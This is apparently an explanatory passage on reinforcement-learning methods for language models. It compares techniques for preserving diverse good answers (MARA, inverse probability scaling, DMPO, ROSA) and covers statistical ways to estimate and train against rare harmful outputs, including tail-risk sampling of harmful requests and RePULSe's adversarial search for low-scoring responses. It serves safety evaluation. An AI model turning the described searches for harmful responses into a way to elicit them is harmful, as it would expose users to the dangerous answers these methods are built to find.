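Rewarding variety alone doesn't achieve this. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) explain that entropy bonuses leave some probability on very bad responses, and that a bonus for differing from other samples can rank a varied but worse policy above a better one.

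Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose in the work on KL penalties, changes the rewards to produce the desired target. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good response and chooses an anchor *z*, the good response that the reference model finds most likely. The new reward is

$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau\\[4pt] r(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

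If A is the anchor and β is 0.1, B's reward becomes 0.10 points higher than A's and C's becomes 0.26 points higher. These bonuses cancel the reference model's preference for A, so the target gives each of the three a third of the probability. The formula replaces scores above the threshold with the anchor's score, so small differences between them no longer matter.

On the task with two valid answers, many MARA runs produced both almost equally often. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended requests, using the top scores in each batch to set the threshold. A second reward model then scored the results.

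| Training method | Score from the second reward model | Functionally different answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, the algorithm MARA modifies | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The evidence is stronger for higher quality than for more modes. Each count of different answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows much sign of an increase. Neither version restored the original model's diversity of meaning.

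MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of modes, which may matter for advice. A long list of hazards can be worded in far more ways than a one-line rule, so if every acceptable wording were equally likely, nearly all the answers would be lists. MARA's drug-design results suggest a similar limit. In one test, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 without it, but these fell into 59 structurally separate groups instead of 67.

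### Drawing outcomes in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides each response's reward by how often its outcome occurs in the sampled group. Suppose 14 of 20 responses have outcome A, 5 have B and 1 has C, and each response has a reward of 1. The scaled rewards per response are then 1.43 for A, 4 for B and 20 for C. The scaled rewards for each outcome total 20, so A no longer gains from being common. In theory, training converges to a state where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

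They tested the new method on grids with several equally rewarded peaks. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, while the new method recovered all four and reduced the error in the learned distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

A program can identify the outcome on a grid, but for safety advice a person or another model has to sort the responses into modes. Each sampled group must also contain the rare mode, and if C makes up 5 per cent of responses, only about a third of groups of eight include it. The rewards also need a meaningful zero. If A, B and C score 1 and D scores 0, the method should eliminate D. Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero, and adding ten points to each score would give D 23 per cent of the responses.

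Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are also designed to sample responses in proportion to reward. They treat probability as a flow through partly written responses. The flow into each partial response must equal the flow out, and the flow that reaches a finished response must equal its reward. Sinha and colleagues note that such methods usually need extra networks or a learned normalising constant. In their grid test, FlowRL, an adaptation of the idea to language models, collapsed to one peak and had the same error as GRPO.

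Li and colleagues blame FlowRL's use of reverse KL, but the failure more likely arose during training, before the policy reached the best solution.

The paper's method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each response in a sampled group a target share that rises with its reward. It then penalises the squared difference between this share and the policy's relative preference for the response. On difficult planning and optimisation problems, solution quality was 43.9 per cent with DMPO and 40.1 per cent with GRPO. Quality means closeness to the best known solution, so the result doesn't directly measure how many approaches the policy still used.

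The group also limits what DMPO can preserve. If all eight responses belong to mode A, DMPO spreads probability evenly over eight versions of A. If seven belong to A and one to C, and all score equally, A still gets seven-eighths of the group's target probability.

### Training on several possible rewards

When the developer doesn't know which good answer a user needs, the reward is uncertain. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues propose ROSA, a method that represents this uncertainty with several reward functions, each with a probability. For each prompt, the policy produces *n* responses, and the set's score under each reward function is the score of its best response. A varied set does well because it probably contains a good response under each function.

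They prove that if several reward functions are equally likely, and each favours a different response, the best policy produces those responses equally often for any *n* of two or more. For unequal probabilities, where function *k* has probability ρ_*k* and favours response *k*, the average grade is

$$\sum_k \rho_k\left[1-(1-\pi_k)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the *n* responses is the one that function *k* favours. Suppose 70 per cent of users need A, 25 per cent need B and 5 per cent need C. When *n* is 2, the best policy never produces C, because the second draw is more likely to help if it is A or B. When *n* is 8, the best policy produces A 45 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 19 per cent.

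Because of that variety, the policy trained with *n* = 8 would suit 41 per cent of users if each received only one answer, whereas always answering in mode A would suit 70 per cent. The method makes more sense when the assistant can offer several answers, or when a later stage of training will choose among them.

Grading a set by its best member also does little to discourage dangerous responses directly. If a set contains seven good responses and the dangerous response D, D contributes no training signal. D's probability can still fall as the good responses become more likely, but a safety developer would want a separate penalty for D.

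### Finding failures that ordinary samples miss

Suppose the policy gives the false reassurance D once in 1,000 responses, and another dangerous answer, F, once in 100,000. A failure with probability *p* can go unseen in the same way as a rare mode in the demonstrations, and the same formula applies. For 10,000 samples, the figures are:

| Probability of the failure | Expected cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
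|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The developer will see about ten cases of D and probably none of F. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing F, the developer would need about 300,000 samples. If a million people a day sent requests like this one, F would appear about ten times a day.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much small samples can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74 per cent of them.

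Mistakes by the automatic judge could explain some of that increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never failed. Someone should therefore read a sample of the flagged answers before the developer treats the figure as a failure rate.

Importance sampling can estimate rare failures with fewer samples. The developer draws responses from an altered model *q* that fails more often, then weights each one by how likely the original model π was to produce it:

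$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the altered model produces F once in ten responses, 500 samples contain about 50 cases. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the correct value. Angell and colleagues found that this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about others.

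The altered model has to cover every kind of failure. Suppose a second failure, G, is as rare as F, and the altered model produces G no more often than the original does. A set of 500 samples then misses G 99.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate is usually half the true total. The method remains correct on average only because the estimate is about 100 times too high when G does appear.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of the altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure. This requires a way to recognise such responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that training a model to do so is itself a rare-event problem, because ordinary sampling supplies only one example per 1/*p*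 responses, where *p* is the probability of the failure.

### Training against rare failures

Estimating how often failures occur does not make them rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) accordingly describes its own method as diagnostic, not defensive. Zhao and colleagues go further with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find low-scoring responses while ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy. Each time the second model finds one, the algorithm lowers the policy's probability of producing it. The second model aims for the distribution

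$$\sigma(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{-\eta\,r(y)}$$

where η sets how strongly it favours low rewards. Suppose D and F score 0, every other response scores 1 and η is 7. If the second model matched this distribution perfectly, 10,000 samples would contain about 5,200 cases of D and 52 of F. Ordinary sampling would give ten cases of D and probably none of F.

D would still outnumber F by 100 to 1, because the formula preserves the ratio between two failures with the same reward, as the ordinary objective does for two good answers. But the distribution depends on the current policy, so as training makes D rarer, F takes up a larger share of the samples.

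Zhao and colleagues train the second model with forward KL because they want it to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. The choice is sensible for a sampler that can't match its target exactly, since missing a failure is worse here than drawing some harmless responses.

The first test of RePULSe used a tiny model that completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so the probability of offensive output could be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little more progress. RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. With two larger models, of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe generally gave a better balance between average performance and very low-scoring responses. Each method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the policy.

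The models tested are small and write at most 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to become harder when a model already fails very rarely. A model trained to find harmful responses would also be dangerous if somebody stole it. The search also depends on the reward model's scores, so if D's calm tone keeps its score from being low, RePULSe's search isn't directed toward it.

### When the reward model is wrong

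Methods that preserve variety also depend on the reward model, and some can make its mistakes more harmful. Suppose the correct rewards are 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D, and the reference model gives D once in 1,000 responses. In the table, each mode counts as a single response, β is 0.1 and MARA's threshold is 0.8.

| Objective | C's share if scored correctly | C's share if wrongly scored 0.3 | D's share if wrongly scored 0.9 |
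|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 5% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| MARA | 33% | 1 in 31,000 | 25% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 33% | 13% | 23% |

MARA works well if the reward model scores C fairly, but it doesn't help if C scores below the threshold. Inverse probability scaling penalises a low score less, because C's probability falls in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. ROSA would give C nothing if none of its reward functions favoured C.

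An undeserved high score for D is more dangerous. The ordinary penalty keeps D rare because the reference model seldom produces it. MARA and inverse probability scaling are designed to remove the disadvantage of being rare, so they raise D from a rare mistake to about a quarter of the answers. Pessimism could lower D's score because D is unfamiliar, but it would probably lower C's score too.

As with personalised scores, a developer therefore needs a separate safety check before equalising the acceptable responses. OpenAI's product reward already provides part of this check, since a safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness. The developer also needs to test the check on rare responses with high scores, because a search for low-scoring responses won't find D if the reward model has wrongly given it a high score. People would have to read and label some of those rare responses.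 If C scores low, the developer needs to compare it fairly with A and B before any of these objectives can make it more common.
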